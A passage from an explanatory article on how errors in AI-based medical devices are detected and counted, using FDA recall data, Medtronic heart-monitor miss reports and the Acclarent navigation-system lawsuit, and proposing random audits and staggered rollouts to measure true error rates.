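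Ren and colleagues found some support for the link with validation, but less than it first seems. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features of the devices, the team estimated that the risk of recall was 39% higher when information about a study was missing, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high.

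Hardware made a clearer difference to recall rates. Manufacturers had recalled 29 of 239 products that combined software with a physical device (12.1%), and 14 of 664 that were software alone (2.1%). A surgical robot belongs to the first group, but a robot can be recalled for a mechanical fault, so the 12.1% rate doesn't measure how often learned models fail. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most frequently reported problem was how people used them (12 devices), followed by the software (11) and the output (10). A device could have more than one problem.

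### Tracing one incident to its cause

When ordinary software fails, investigators can often follow the fault step by step. In 2022, Intuitive introduced a test to find damaged screws in the arms of its da Vinci robots. In November 2025, it told hospitals to stop using certain systems because the test did not alert technicians when an arm failed it, and arms that should have been replaced stayed in use. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) covers 219 units. Investigators could find the missing alert, correct it, and identify the affected robots.

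A learned model has no such line of code. Reuters found at least 16 reports that heart monitors from the US company Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors sit under the skin and use a learned model to sort real events from false alarms. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed and to "user confusion", but declined to explain each case fully.

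Depending on whom one believes, the model therefore failed 16 times or once. Secrecy is the main obstacle to settling this. An outside cardiologist with the stored heart recordings and the same version of the software could rerun the recordings and count the misses in an afternoon. Opacity would matter only after that, because even Medtronic may be unable to say which feature of the heartbeat misled the model in the one event that the monitor did miss, or which other patients have similar heartbeats. Neither number gives a miss rate, since nobody knows how many real events the monitors have recorded in other patients, including misses that went unnoticed.

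Ralph's case shows how hard it can be for a patient to get information that a company keeps secret. Before suing, she asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions and hand over documents. She wanted to know whether her injury was the fault of the surgeon, the staff who monitored her nerves, or the navigation system. Her lawyer asked who had checked that the software was not making "predictive guesses about the anatomy". The trial court granted her request, but an appeals court ordered it to deny the request, in an opinion by Walker (2024), *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*. Ralph had not shown why she needed the material before filing a suit, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the supplier of the AI. The ruling did not consider whether the system was defective.

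Design documents could show how Acclarent had tested the software. To establish what happened in the operating room, investigators would also need a recording of the instrument's position as shown on the screen and independent evidence of where the instrument actually was, such as a scan taken soon afterwards. If the two positions differed, investigators could rerun the stored data with the learned part switched off. If the error remained, it would point to calibration or tracking. If the error disappeared, the likely cause would be the model or its connection to the rest of the system, even if no one could explain the model's weights.

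### Data that would give a true error rate

Calculating a true error rate requires a count of all uses and a way of finding errors that does not depend on complaints. The count is easy to get for a robot, which can log every operation along with the software version, the instruments attached and the hospital.

To find the errors, a manufacturer could have experts review recordings of operations chosen at random from the log, using a definition of error fixed in advance. Suppose hospitals performed 50,000 operations and reported 10 wrong positions, which would suggest a rate of 0.02%. If reviewers then found four such errors in 2,000 random operations, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, ten times higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.5%. A sample this size is affordable to review, and it includes errors that nobody noticed at the time.

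The manufacturer also has to link the log to hospital records or to insurance claims like those in the Medicare study to catch harm that appears months later. The FDA already lets some manufacturers base their reports on registries, health records or claims. Combining records from different countries would also help. Ren and colleagues searched US reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found 77 AI devices, only 16 of which appeared in both sources.

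Even an error rate does not show how much the AI contributed, because that requires comparing similar operations with and without it. A manufacturer could release an update to randomly chosen hospitals six months before the rest and compare the two groups during that time. Differences in surgeons, patients and reporting habits would largely even out, and publicity would reach both groups at once. It is too late to do this for the original change to TruDi, but Integra could still count operations by month and software version, and check whether position errors per operation rose when hospitals installed the AI or when they received the miscalibrated instruments.
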